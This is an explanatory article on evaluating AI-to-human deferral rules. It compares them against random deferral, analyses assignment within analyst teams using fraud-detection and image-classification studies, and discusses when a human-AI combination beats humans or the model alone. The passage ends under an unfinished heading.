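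The equivalent rate becomes unstable when the average human advantage is small. If humans lead by one point instead of eight, half a point of extra accuracy matches the gain from deferring another fifty percent of cases at random. A rule that scores above the humans' own 88% has no equivalent rate, because random deferral cannot exceed 88%. The conversion into hours assumes that the cases the rule selects take no longer to review than ordinary ones.

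### Accuracy-deferral curves

An accuracy-deferral curve plots a system's accuracy against its deferral rate. Random deferral gives a straight line, and every rule that ranks the cases has a curve with the same two endpoints. The vertical distance from the line to a rule's curve is the selection gain at that rate. The horizontal distance is how much more random deferral it would take to reach the same accuracy.

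The slope of the curve is how much more accurate humans are than the model on the next cases in the queue. With a good ranking, the curve starts steep and flattens as the most useful deferrals run out. If the model is more accurate than humans on the last cases in the queue, the curve peaks and then falls.

Soen and colleagues drew such curves for CIFAR-100 and two sets of medical images, PathMNIST (colon tissue) and DermaMNIST (skin lesions). The base model and the expert were both ResNets, a standard family of image-recognition networks, with 8 to 56 layers. In some experiments, the researchers deliberately damaged the training data for both networks by randomising the labels of ten classes, making most classes rare, or keeping only 20% of the images outside a chosen speciality. Each trained deferral rule was a small network that took only the base model's output probabilities as input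 and learned from undamaged data.

The table gives selection gains in percentage points at a deferral rate of 20%, calculated from accuracy figures reported by Soen and colleagues. "Two-stage" is an existing method that trains a deferral score with a specially designed loss function. "Regression" predicts the difference between the two networks' correctness, the same quantity that appears in the covariance. "Density ratio" is one version of the method that Soen and colleagues propose. It compares the kinds of cases each network does well on.

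| Data (layers in base model and expert) | Random deferral's accuracy | Confidence | Two-stage | Regression | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, clean (14, 56) | 66.03% | 2.18 | 1.11 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-100, clean (8, 32) | 62.09% | 2.09 | 1.46 | 2.47 | 2.22 |
| PathMNIST, clean (8, 14) | 85.25% | 1.66 | 1.85 | 1.62 | 1.68 |
| CIFAR-100, label noise (14, 56) | 57.73% | 1.40 | 1.01 | 2.07 | 1.71 |
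| CIFAR-100, rare classes (8, 32) | 40.60% | 0.83 | 0.64 | 2.68 | 1.97 |
| PathMNIST, specialist (8, 14) | 84.64% | 2.46 | 3.10 | 0.33 | 2.41 |
| DermaMNIST, specialist (8, 8) | 75.24% | 0.52 | −0.86 | 1.26 | 1.28 |

On clean data, confidence does about as well as the trained rules. The differences are larger on damaged data. With rare classes, regression gains more than three times as much over random deferral as confidence does. Deferring 20% of those images matches the accuracy of randomly deferring about 39% when they are chosen by confidence, and about 81% when they are chosen by regression.

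No method does best throughout. Regression barely beats random deferral on the specialist version of PathMNIST, where the two-stage method does best. But the two-stage method falls below random deferral on DermaMNIST at every tabulated rate from 15% upwards. Soen and colleagues count a result as a failure if it is closer to random deferral than to the best method at that rate, and by this measure their own approach failed least often.

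In both specialist experiments the expert is less accurate on average than the base model, so a method can gain over random deferral without improving on the base model. Regression on PathMNIST, for example, stays at about 85.0% accuracy for deferral rates up to 25%, almost exactly what the base model achieves alone.

The published error bars cover only part of the uncertainty. Soen and colleagues retrained each deferral rule eleven times but kept the base model and the expert fixed, so the bars reflect variation in training the rule but not in which images were in the test set. DermaMNIST has 2,005 test images, so the confidence rule's gain of 0.52 points there equals about ten images.

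A more serious limitation for human-AI collaboration is that none of the experts was a person. Two networks of the same family, trained on the same images, may well make errors on the same images. A dermatologist's errors could overlap less with a network's, which would leave more to gain from selection, or they could occur on cases that the network doesn't flag as unusual. The experiments show how to read a curve and how methods can fail, but their selection gains don't estimate what would be achieved with human experts.

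### Area scores and uplift modelling

Some evaluations summarise a whole curve by the area between it and the random line. This area is the selection gain averaged over all deferral rates from 0% to 100%. In the 1,000-case example, the random line averages 84% accuracy and perfect routing averages 94.4%, so the largest possible area is 10.4 points.

An area score is convenient when the deferral rate is not yet known, but it gives weight to rates that an organisation could never use. On DermaMNIST, deferring by confidence beats random deferral at every rate that Soen and colleagues tabulate up to 25%, and falls below it at 50% and 75%. Joining their results with straight lines gives an average gain of about −0.2 points. That negative score would mislead a clinic with enough staff to review a fifth of its images. The clinic should look at the gain at 20%, or average the gain only over the rates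 it could staff.

Uplift modelling uses almost the same plot. It predicts how much a treatment, such as a marketing offer, will change each person's behaviour, so that a company can treat the people the offer will affect most. Analysts plot the total effect against the share of people treated, which gives a Qini curve, and compare it with a straight line for treating the same number at random. The Qini coefficient is based on the area between the two. In deferral, sending a case to a human is the treatment, and $H_i - M_i$ is its effect.

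Deferral is often easier to evaluate than an offer to customers. A company never observes how the same customer would have behaved both with and without the offer, so it has to estimate effects by comparing groups. A researcher with a test set can record the model's answer and a human's answer on every case and directly calculate the effect of deferring each one. A bank can't do this if it has human answers only for the applications it deferred.

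### The objection that random deferral is too weak

A sceptic might say that beating random deferral proves very little, because any rule with some information about the cases should do so, and confidence-based deferral often does. On this view, confidence-based deferral is the only baseline worth reporting.

Comparing a deferral rule with random deferral measures the gain from selecting which examples to defer, and comparing it with confidence-based deferral measures the gain from training the rule. On CIFAR-100 with rare classes, regression at a 20% deferral rate is about 3.6 points more accurate than the base model alone. The expert's higher average accuracy accounts for 0.9 points, choosing by confidence would add 0.8, and training the rule adds the remaining 1.9. On clean CIFAR-100 with the 14- and 56-layer networks, the same rule still gains from selection and improves on the base model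 by 2.8 points, but training was unnecessary because the rule scores 0.2 points below confidence.

Random deferral is sometimes a harder baseline to beat than confidence-based deferral. At a 50% deferral rate on DermaMNIST, the trained two-stage method scores 73.50%, confidence-based deferral 73.32%, and random deferral 74.16%. The base model alone scores about 76%. A study that compared the two-stage method only with confidence-based deferral could report a small gain, even though random deferral and the base model alone both do better.

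The sceptic's objection is stronger for large test sets, where a gain can be statistically significant but too small to be useful. With a million cases in the proportions of the earlier example, a correlation of 0.01 between deferral and the human's advantage would put a rule ten standard deviations above random deferral. The selection gain would be about 0.2 percentage points, which might not justify building and maintaining the rule.

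A trained rule is most likely to beat a confidence rule when the expert's strengths vary from case to case and the available features predict those strengths. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* tests this on ImageNet with a second classifier trained on all the dog images and a varying fraction of the others. When the classifier was trained on all the other images too, the confidence rule was highly competitive. When the fraction fell to 4% or 2%, trained rules did better, especially at low deferral rates, because they learned to defer the dog images. If the features do not predict where the second classifier will succeed, a trained rule may perform about the same as a confidence rule.

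Training can also produce gains that disappear on new cases. With 8% of the other images included, the second classifier's advantage was harder to predict. A rule trained to predict the difference in correctness severely overfitted, even though it was a small network with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units. A selection gain measured on the training cases is therefore poor evidence of skill. Random deferral can be hard to beat on new cases, and some trained rules for fraud review have failed to beat it.

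## Random assignment within a human team

When several people can receive deferred cases, a deferral system has to choose which cases to defer and who gets each one. Either choice can be random or learned, and a single random baseline can't show which choice produced a gain.

### The four combinations

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applications, a model, and two analysts, Ana and Ben, who can review 100 applications each. The model and both analysts are each right on 90% of the 600 ordinary applications. Of the other 400, 200 have unusual documents and 200 have unusual addresses, and the model is right on 60% of each kind. Ana is right on 95% of the applications with unusual documents and 75% of those with unusual addresses. Ben is right on 75% of those with unusual documents and 95% of those with unusual addresses. Over the whole batch, the model is 78% accurate and each analyst is 88% accurate.

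The table gives the system's expected accuracy when 200 applications go to the analysts:

| | Each case goes to a random analyst | Each case goes to the better-suited analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Random cases | 80.0% | 80.8% |
| Unusual cases, half of each kind | 83.0% | 85.0% |

The top left cell is ordinary random deferral. The bottom left cell differs from it only in which cases are deferred, so choosing cases adds 3 points. The bottom right cell differs from the bottom left only in who receives those cases, so matching cases to analysts adds another 2. If a study reported only the top left and bottom right cells, readers could not tell how much of the 5-point gain came from each change.

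The covariance from the previous section extends to teams with one extra term. Let $\bar H_i$ be the team's average correctness on case i, with each person weighted by their share of the deferred cases, and let $H_{i,j(i)}$ be the correctness of the person who actually receives it. Then

$$A_{\text{rule}} - E[A_{\text{random}}] = \operatorname{Cov}(D,\,\bar H-M) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\,\big(H_{i,j(i)}-\bar H_i\big).$$

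The first term is the gain from choosing which cases to defer if people receive them at random, which is 3 points in the example. The second is the gain from matching cases to people, which is 2 points.

Matching adds 2 points on the unusual cases and only 0.8 on random ones, because Ana and Ben are equally good at ordinary applications. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* gives a formula for this. Suppose the first of two people takes a share α of the cases. The first is better on a share $p_1$ of them, by $g_1$ on average, and the second is better on a share $p_2$, by $g_2$. If capacity allows every such case to go to the better person, matching raises accuracy on the deferred cases by

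$$(1-\alpha)\,p_1 g_1 + \alpha\,p_2 g_2.$$

When the deferred cases are random, Ana and Ben are each better by 20 points on a fifth of the cases they share. Matching each case to the better person, rather than assigning it at random, therefore adds 4 points on the deferred cases, or 0.8 points over the whole batch. When the deferred cases are unusual, each person is better by 20 points on half of them, so matching adds 10 points on the deferred cases, or 2 points over the whole batch.

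The same paper shows that when everyone must receive a fixed share of the work, a rule that learns only each person's average accuracy has, in the long run, the same expected accuracy as random assignment. The best analyst gets the same share of cases either way, and the rule has no information about which cases those should be.

### The same cases for different analysts

Alves and colleagues ran the comparison in the bottom row of the table with simulated fraud analysts. They used the workflow in which the model declines the highest-scoring 5% of applications, so every version sent the analysts the same applications. One version assigned applications to analysts at random. In two learned versions, a trained model first predicted how likely each analyst was to wrongly decline or accept each application. The greedy version then assigned applications one at a time, each to the available analyst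 with the lowest predicted loss. The linear version used linear programming to minimise total predicted loss across the whole batch.

The table shows average losses on the test data for batches of 5,000 applications, with a 20% deferral rate, equal capacities and no absences. A missed fraud counts as 1 and a wrongly declined customer as about 0.054. The model alone had a loss of 918.

| Team | Random analyst | Greedy matching | Linear matching |
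|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 752 | 778 | 782 |
| Standard analysts | 739 | 773 | 773 |
| Analysts swayed by the model's score | 816 | 875 | 808 |
| Analysts who rely on few features | 752 | 767 | 738 |
| Analysts biased against older customers | 724 | 726 | 711 |

With the mixed team, random assignment had the lowest average loss in all 16 settings, which varied the batch size, the deferral rate, absences and individual capacities. In a few settings its lead was smaller than the variation between runs. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to estimate the analysts' error rates well. The learned versions mostly reduced wrongful declines but let more fraud through. They also made the rates of wrongful decline for older and younger customers slightly more equal, which the loss does not include.

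Linear matching did better than random assignment in all 12 settings with the last three types of team. Alves and colleagues think these analysts may be easier to model, because they follow one dominant feature or simpler patterns. But useful predictions of error can still lead to poor assignments if the batch is divided up badly. With analysts swayed by the model's score, greedy matching used the same predictions as linear matching and had a much higher loss than random assignment.

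This experiment does not measure the value of choosing cases by fraud score, because it has no version in which cases are chosen at random. The fall in loss from 918 to 752 combines the effects of that choice, the analysts' average advantage, and a change in which applications the model declines by itself.

### DeCCaF: nine analysts and a classifier

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* introduced the DeCCaF method and compared it with an assignment that was random in both respects. The experiments used the same artificial bank data, but tested only applications that an alert model had flagged as suspicious. The paper's two alert rates, 5% and 15%, are the shares of legitimate applications that this model flagged in the validation month, not deferral rates.

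Nine simulated analysts and a second classifier, trained on alerts, then divided the alerts about equally, so the deferral rate was about 90%. The researchers acknowledge that a real classifier could handle a far larger share. They used equal shares to test whether the assignment methods could model every analyst's behaviour.

For training, each past alert had gone to one randomly chosen analyst, giving about 2,900 decisions per analyst. DeCCaF works in three steps:

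1. Train the classifier to estimate the probability that an alert is fraud.
2. Train a single model of the whole team, which takes an alert and an analyst's identity and predicts the probability that this analyst will be right.
3. For each batch, use an optimisation program to find the assignment with the highest total predicted correctness that respects everyone's capacity.

Training weights each example by the cost of getting it wrong, so that the predictions reflect costs as well as error rates.

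The rival learned method, one-vs-all, trains a separate model for each analyst. It sends each alert to the analyst with the highest score, or to the next highest if that analyst is at capacity. Random assignment distributes alerts randomly among the analysts and the classifier until each reaches capacity.

The researchers tested six scenarios, combining the two alert rates with three values of λ, the cost of a wrongful decline divided by the cost of a missed fraud. At λ = 0.057, for example, a missed fraud costs about 17.5 times as much as a wrongful decline. Each scenario had 25 test variations, pairing each of five random versions of the training data with each of five sets of capacities. The table gives average costs per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud costing 1. The second-to-last column, calculated from these costs, is random assignment's saving over the classifier alone as a share of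 DeCCaF's saving.

| Alert rate | λ | Classifier only | Random | One-vs-all | DeCCaF | Saving already achieved by random | Variations in which DeCCaF beat random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 94% | 56% |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 | 49% | 100% |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 | 48% | 100% |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 61% | 88% |
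| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 | 62% | 96% |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 | 45% | 100% |

In the second row, DeCCaF reduces the cost from 4.58 to 3.4, and random assignment accounts for about half of that reduction. The other half, 0.6 per 100 alerts, equals the cost of about ten wrongful declines. It comes from DeCCaF making better assignments than chance, which it did in all 25 variations.

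The experiment can't show how much of that 0.6 came from choosing cases and how much from matching them to analysts. At a 90% deferral rate, choosing cases means choosing which tenth of the alerts to leave with the classifier. To reduce the cost by 0.6 per 100 alerts through this choice alone, DeCCaF would have had to find a tenth on which randomly assigned analysts cost 5.4 more per 100 alerts than the classifier. The cost of random assignment implies that the analysts' average over all alerts was only about 3.9 per 100. Matching therefore probably contributed a good part of the gain, but confirming this would take a run in which DeCCaF chose the cases and analysts were assigned at random.

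### Where the learned methods did no better than chance

One-vs-all did no better than random assignment in three of the six scenarios. Its costs were 0.84, 0.87 and 3.55, compared with 0.80, 0.87 and 3.5 for random assignment. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in all three, so these results don't show that one-vs-all was worse. In the last of these scenarios, its cost was 11% lower than that of the classifier alone, which would have looked like evidence of good assignment without the random baseline.

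DeCCaF's weak result came at the 5% alert rate with λ = 0.0114, where it beat random assignment in 14 of 25 variations (56%). Under the researchers' significance test, any share between 28% and 68% is inconclusive. Even the clearer results deserve some caution, because all 25 variations in a scenario use the same team of nine analysts. A different team might change the costs by more than the published intervals suggest.

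At λ = 0.0114, both learned methods ranked the analysts' correctness worse than chance at both alert rates. Each had an area under the ROC curve below 0.5, the value expected from random scores. This area is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct decision than to a randomly chosen wrong one.

A likely reason is that costly errors are rare. In these two scenarios, the analysts let fraud through in about 0.3% of their decisions, or roughly nine times in 2,900. The models therefore had very few examples of these errors to learn from, even though they make up almost half of the analysts' total cost.

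The classifier's correctness was still predictable in these scenarios, so the researchers point out that a learned method could gain by selecting which alerts to leave with the classifier, even if it could not determine which analyst should get the rest. That may explain why DeCCaF still beat random assignment in 88% of variations at the 15% alert rate.

### Why each analyst had to be cheaper than automatic rejection

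The researchers required each simulated analyst to cost less, on average, than automatically declining every alert. They argue that randomly assigning alerts to an analyst who costs more than that would harm the whole system. Random assignment gives each analyst a representative sample of alerts, so the bank would save money by automatically declining that analyst's share. A learned rule could still use such an analyst by sending them only the alerts they handle well.

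To meet the requirement, the researchers capped each analyst's intended average cost at 70% of the cost of declining everything. They drew the intended costs from a distribution centred on the classifier's own cost, then lowered any draw that exceeded the cap. At the 5% alert rate with λ = 0.057, the classifier's cost was 4.58, only slightly below the 4.79 for declining everything. Seventy percent of 4.79 is about 3.35, so if the two costs were similarly close when the researchers set up the team, the cap would have lowered most of the draws. On the test alerts, the analysts' average cost was about 3.9, which is above 3.35 but still below the classifier's cost. The analysts' average advantage, and therefore the finding that random assignment captures half the saving, is partly a result of how the researchers set up the team.

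The requirement does not guarantee that an analyst is better than the classifier. At the 15% alert rate with λ = 0.285, declining everything has a cost of 26.36 and the classifier has a cost of 6.93. An analyst could have more than twice the classifier's cost and still be well under the cap.

Random assignment also keeps performance records comparable, since every analyst sees the same mix of alerts. The researchers warn that a learned system might give the hardest alerts to the best analysts and make those analysts look worse in routine evaluations. They suggest occasionally sending each analyst randomly chosen alerts. The analysts' decisions on those alerts would also supply the random sample of reviews that a random baseline needs.

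### Random assignment when the data change

Pearson (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, tested assignment methods on the same bank data after corrupting a fifth of the test alerts. Five noise settings altered only the numerical features, only the categorical features, or all features at a low, medium or high level. The main comparison used five simulated analysts, drawn in each run from a pool of fifteen, and a deferral rate of 40%. At that rate, the analysts could review all the corrupted alerts and an equal number of ordinary ones.

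Random assignment deferred a random subset of alerts. Rejection learning deferred the alerts that looked least like the training data, but gave them to analysts at random. One-vs-all learned both which alerts to defer and which analyst should get each one. Pearson also proposed two methods. Density-softmax lowers the system's confidence on unfamiliar alerts. The conformal method sends unfamiliar alerts to the analysts with the best average records, as far as capacity allows, and uses one-vs-all for the rest.

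The table gives average costs per 100 alerts over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Noise | Random | Rejection learning | One-vs-all | Density-softmax | Conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 5.25 ± 0.06 | 5.36 ± 0.32 | 5.07 ± 0.46 | 4.93 ± 0.39 | 5.06 ± 0.28 |
| Categorical | 5.31 ± 0.23 | 5.23 ± 0.10 | 5.07 ± 0.21 | 4.80 ± 0.07 | 4.81 ± 0.13 |
| Low | 5.70 ± 0.19 | 5.39 ± 0.22 | 5.55 ± 0.27 | 5.17 ± 0.10 | 5.18 ± 0.13 |
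| Medium | 6.04 ± 0.18 | 5.71 ± 0.22 | 5.84 ± 0.15 | 5.41 ± 0.17 | 5.25 ± 0.14 |
| High | 6.08 ± 0.07 | 5.75 ± 0.12 | 5.89 ± 0.18 | 5.48 ± 0.09 | 4.83 ± 0.21 |

Random assignment had the highest average cost in four of the five settings, although Pearson writes that it did so consistently. With numerical noise, rejection learning had a higher average cost (5.36, compared with 5.25 for random assignment), but the interval for random assignment lies entirely inside the one for rejection learning, so the data don't establish which is worse. The intervals for random assignment and one-vs-all also overlap in every setting. The evidence that the new methods have lower costs than random assignment is stronger, since their intervals lie clearly below random assignment's in every setting except numerical noise.

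Rejection learning and random assignment both give alerts to random analysts, so comparing them isolates the effect of choosing which alerts to defer. Choosing unfamiliar alerts saved about 0.3 per 100 at the low, medium and high noise levels, 0.08 with categorical noise, and nothing with numerical noise. Comparing one-vs-all with rejection learning does not isolate the value of matching alerts to analysts, because the two methods differ in which alerts they defer as well as in who receives them.

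Pearson also found that costs fell as the deferral rate rose from 10% to 50%, and attributed this to the analysts being better than the classifier on changed data. If so, deferring more cases at random would also lower costs, and the curves for the two new methods are evidence of good selection only if they fall faster than the line for random deferral. Pearson's plots of cost against deferral rate don't include that line.

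None of the three fraud experiments assigned random cases to well-matched analysts. Alves and colleagues also did not test assigning random cases to random analysts, and the DeCCaF experiments did not include a condition that assigned chosen cases to random analysts. These combinations would be easy to add because a simulated analyst can answer every alert. For instance, a researcher could keep the alerts that DeCCaF defers but shuffle them among the analysts.

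### What simulation settles in advance

All three fraud experiments simulate analysts with the same kind of formula, which flips the correct answer with a probability that depends on the application's features and the model's score. Each analyst has different weights for the features and different base rates for the two types of error. This is more realistic than giving an analyst the same error rate on every case, but it relies on assumptions about several things that would be unknown in a real bank.

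The researchers choose the analysts' average accuracy, which determines how much random deferral can gain. They also choose how strongly errors depend on features available to a model, which limits how much a learned rule can add. Real analysts might make errors for reasons absent from the data, and their accuracy might change with fatigue or the cases they receive.

Pearson's noise tests may also overstate the benefit of sending unfamiliar cases to people. Corrupting an application hides information from the classifier, which sees only the features. But the simulation still starts from the correct answer when it generates an analyst's response, even if the corrupted features change the chance of an error. A real analyst reading the corrupted application would lose information too.

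### Capacity limits and changing teams in 2026

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* includes a random control that sends each task to an agent, human or machine, with a fixed probability equal to that agent's target share of the work. The learned policies have the same target shares, so the comparison measures how much they gain from using each task's features.

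When each agent must receive a fixed share of tasks, the best policy subtracts a penalty for each agent's time from the probability that the agent will be right, then assigns the task to the agent with the highest result. Suppose a senior radiologist has a 95% chance of reading a scan correctly and a junior one has a 90% chance. If the penalty is 8 percentage points for the senior and zero for the junior, the scan goes to the junior. The researchers' algorithm learns the probabilities as tasks arrive. It raises an agent's penalty when that agent has received more than their share, and lowers it as the excess shrinks.

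In the main experiments, two agents divided each stream of tasks, and the researchers varied their shares and averaged the results over 100 random orderings. The learned policies had lower error rates than random assignment on medical images, bank marketing records, exam questions and noisy photographs. The photograph experiment is the most relevant here because it paired an image-recognition network with a human annotator whose answers came from a real dataset rather than a simulation. But with only one person, choosing which cases go to a human also determines which person gets them, so the experiment can't measure the value of matching cases to people within a team. The researchers report the same advantage over random assignment in experiments with more than two agents.

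*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* studies teams whose membership and skills change. Its main experiment classifies 100,000 news stories into four categories, with three simulated experts. At the start, each expert is always right on two categories and guesses on the other two. The experts' specialities and availability change during the experiment. The system receives feedback only on whether the answer it used was correct.

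The experts were highly accurate on the stories they received, and the system's accuracy rose as their skills shifted. But for this experiment, the main text has no random control showing how many correct answers deferring at random to the same experts would have produced. In the experiment with human annotations of photographs, the learned system beat the rule that defers by confidence and picks an expert at random, but the two may have deferred at different rates.

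A random control for a changing team has to match the timing of deferrals as well as their number. Suppose an expert is right on 90% of cases in the first half of a stream and 60% in the second, and a rule sends her 300 cases from the first half and 100 from the second. Even if the rule picks cases at random within each half, she will average 82.5% accuracy, compared with 75% if the 400 cases were spread evenly. An evaluator who drew the random cases from the whole stream would mistake that 7.5-point difference for skill at choosing cases. The evaluator can avoid this error by drawing 300 random cases from the first half and 100 from the second, and giving them only to experts available at the time.

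## Complementarity and the accuracy of humans alone

A human-AI system achieves complementarity if it is more accurate than the humans alone and more accurate than the model alone:

$$A > \max(a_H,\,a_M).$$

Complementarity requires a human-AI system to be more accurate than both the humans alone and the model alone, so a tie with the better of the two does not count. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls this "synergy" and uses "augmentation" for the weaker result of beating the humans alone. If the humans are more accurate than the model on average, any system that beats them also beats the model, so beating the humans is enough for complementarity.

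### Why random deferral cannot reach it

The expected accuracy of random deferral is a weighted average of $a_M$ and $a_H$, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. In the batch of 1,000 cases from the earlier sections, where the model is 80% accurate and the humans are 88% accurate, it is at most 88%, whatever the deferral rate.

A single draw of random deferral can be more accurate than humans alone. If the bank sends all but ten randomly chosen cases to its analysts, the model does better than the analysts on those ten by chance in about one draw in five. At a deferral rate of 20%, a draw practically never exceeds the analysts' accuracy of 88%, which is more than ten standard deviations above the expected accuracy of random deferral.

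The limit on expected accuracy depends on the earlier assumption that people's answers do not change with their workload. If a lighter workload makes people more accurate, even random deferral could be more accurate than having the same people decide every case.

### How large the selection gain has to be

Write G for a rule's selection gain. The rule's accuracy is then $(1-r)\,a_M + r\,a_H + G$. If the humans are better on average, this exceeds $a_H$ when

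$$G > (1-r)(a_H-a_M).$$

In the example, a rule that defers 20% of cases needs a selection gain of more than 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 points to be more accurate than humans alone. Rule A is clearly better than random deferral, but its gain is only 3.4 points. Its accuracy is 85%, three points below humans alone. This shortfall has a standard error of about 1.3 points and a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 5.5 points, so rule A is probably less accurate than the humans.

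The shortfall comes from the 800 cases that rule A leaves with the model:

$$A_{\text{rule}} - a_H = (1-r)\,(\text{model accuracy on kept cases} - \text{human accuracy on kept cases}).$$

The model is right on 85% of those cases, and the humans would have been right on 88.75%. A rule can beat both the humans and the model only if each handles cases on which it is more accurate than the other. Rule A gives the humans such cases, but they would also have been more accurate on the cases it leaves to the model.

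The table shows how the requirement changes with the deferral rate in this batch. Gains and leads are in percentage points.

| Deferral rate | Random deferral's accuracy | Selection gain needed to match humans alone | Human lead needed on the deferred cases | Selection gain of perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.4% | 7.6 | Impossible | 4.6 |
| 10% | 80.8% | 7.2 | 80 | 9.2 |
| 20% | 81.6% | 6.4 | 40 | 14.4 |
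| 50% | 84.0% | 4.0 | 16 | 12.0 |
| 80% | 86.4% | 1.6 | 10 | 9.6 |

At a deferral rate of 80%, the humans need a lead of just over 10 points on the deferred cases, about 2 points more than their average lead of 8. At 10%, they need a lead of more than 80 points, so more than 80% of the deferred cases would have to be ones that the model gets wrong and the humans get right.

Complementarity is also easier to achieve when the difference between the two parties is small. In Bailo's Doom experiment, the small model Laya was only two points behind the larger one, so at a deferral rate of 30%, a selection gain of 1.4 points would have matched the larger model. Deferring by confidence produced a gain of about 7 points.

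### Two limits

Perfect routing gets a case right whenever at least one party does, so its accuracy equals the humans' accuracy plus the share of cases that only the model gets right. In the example this is 88% + 8% = 96%, so no routing rule can beat the humans by more than 8 points. If the model were never right where the humans were wrong, no rule could beat the humans.

The deferral rate sets another limit. Each deferral adds at most one correct answer, so a rule's accuracy cannot exceed $a_M + r$. To beat the humans it needs

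$$r > a_H - a_M.$$

A rule therefore cannot be complementary if it defers a smaller share of cases than the average human advantage. In the example, it must defer at least 8% of cases. If an online shop's model and analysts performed like those in the batch, but the analysts could review only 5% of purchases, the shop could reach at most 85% accuracy. The shop can check this before it builds anything, using only the two average accuracies.

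Perfect routing reaches its maximum accuracy of 96% at deferral rates between 16% and 92%. Below 16%, the humans cannot take all 160 cases that only they get right. Above 92%, they have to take some of the 80 that only the model gets right.

### What each result justifies

If the humans are more accurate on average, a deferral rule's accuracy can fall below random deferral, between random deferral and humans alone, or above humans alone.

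A rule that is less accurate than random deferral but more accurate than the model alone, such as rule B at 81%, is no reason for the bank to stop deferring. But if the shortfall from random deferral is too large to be due to chance, the bank would do better to defer the same number of cases at random. The human decisions on those cases would also be a random sample for estimating $a_H$.

Rule A is more accurate than random deferral but less accurate than humans alone. The bank has good reason to use it if the analysts can review only a fifth of the cases. If they can review every case, switching to rule A adds 30 errors per 1,000 cases and saves 800 reviews, or about 27 reviews for each extra error. That could be worthwhile if errors cost the bank little, but the bank should then justify the switch as a way to save reviews, not to improve accuracy.

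Suppose a rule defers 200 cases, including 105 that only the humans get right and 15 that only the model gets right. On the other 80, the humans and the model are either both right or both wrong. The rule's accuracy is 89%. The bank should prefer this rule even if its analysts have time to decide every case, because the model makes fewer errors than they would on the 800 cases that are not deferred.

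When the model is more accurate than humans on average, the combination has to beat the model alone to show complementarity. A combined accuracy between that of humans and that of the model is much harder to justify, because running the model on every case takes no reviewers' time.

### Whether to demand complementarity when staff are short

Many organisations cannot have people decide every case, so the accuracy of humans alone may not be a fair standard. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that most people expect a combined system to beat both the human and the AI alone, since otherwise they would use the better one by itself. This assumes that the better one is available. A shop that can review only 5% of its purchases has no all-human option, and by the formula above, complementarity may be impossible for it too. If so, an excellent deferral rule and a useless one would both fail to achieve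 complementarity.

Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar exception for the opposite case, where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. They then consider it useful to ask only whether the human-AI system outperforms humans alone. By the same reasoning, when humans lack the capacity to review every case, the relevant comparisons are with the model alone and with other ways of choosing the same number of cases for human review.

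The humans-alone score is still worth measuring. Capacity depends partly on budgets, and the three points between rule A and humans alone show how much accuracy the bank could gain with more staff. The score also matters when a firm introduces deferral to shrink a team that used to decide everything. Such a firm could truthfully report that its new system beats both the model and random deferral, even though customers receive worse decisions than before. Complementarity is therefore a poor requirement for a team that cannot grow, but anyone who claims that the combination is better than the people it replaces needs to show it.

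### When the model is far more accurate

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested deferral where people alone were much less accurate than the model. They gave 1,886 questions from nine datasets to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and to about 420 people recruited online. The questions covered general knowledge, factual search, long documents and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. The model's answer was the most common of 20 attempts, and the humans' answer was the majority answer of three people. They left one dataset out of the deferral experiments because the model answered 98.3% of its test questions correctly.

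On the 952 remaining test questions, the model was right on 68.9% and the human majority on 49.9%. Random deferral therefore lowers expected accuracy by 1.9 points for every 10% of questions deferred. To beat the model alone, a rule that defers a fraction r of questions needs a selection gain of more than r × 19 points over random deferral at the same rate.

The best systems reached 69.3%, 0.4 points above the model. This lead amounts to four questions, three from a factual search dataset and one from a set of graduate-level science questions, and is compatible with no complementarity. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, barely above the 5% false-positive rate that such tests normally allow.

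The rules that scored 69.3% kept the model's answer whenever its confidence reached a threshold, so those questions needed no human. Below the threshold, the rules also used the humans' confidence, so people had to answer these questions even though the system might then discard their answers. A simpler rule that used only the model's confidence scored 69.2%, and it could decide whether to defer each question before any human answered it.

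On 8.9% of questions, the human majority was right and the model wrong, so perfect routing would have reached about 78% accuracy. The systems achieved less than a twentieth of that potential gain. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model's confidence scores, which were too similar for right and wrong answers. On the three deception datasets, the area under the ROC curve was about 0.5, so the scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

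The humans were less far behind on questions where the model had low confidence. On 122 test questions chosen this way, the model's accuracy was 37.7% and the human majority's was 35.2%, a gap of 2.5 points instead of 19. Because the humans were still less accurate, deferring these questions to them would not beat the model alone. Other signals might work better, such as the number of steps a question requires. In the factual search dataset, all 12 questions that only the humans got right needed a single lookup, while the model was better at chaining several facts together. However, the researchers noticed this pattern only after examining the errors, and nobody has yet tested it on new questions.

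Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the model's two most likely answers. On the 122 low-confidence questions, this raised the human majority's accuracy from 35.2% to 38.5%, slightly above the model's, but lowered the accuracy of perfect routing from 53.3% to 51.6%. Help that makes people agree with the model can raise their average accuracy while removing some of the cases that only they would have got right. The evidence for this is mixed, however, because perfect routing improved from 49.7% to 53.0% when each person's answer was counted separately.

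The participants were not domain experts, and specialists might have done much better on the science questions. Participants could also consult other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively, so the 49.9% is not a pure measure of how people perform unaided.

### One person or a majority of three

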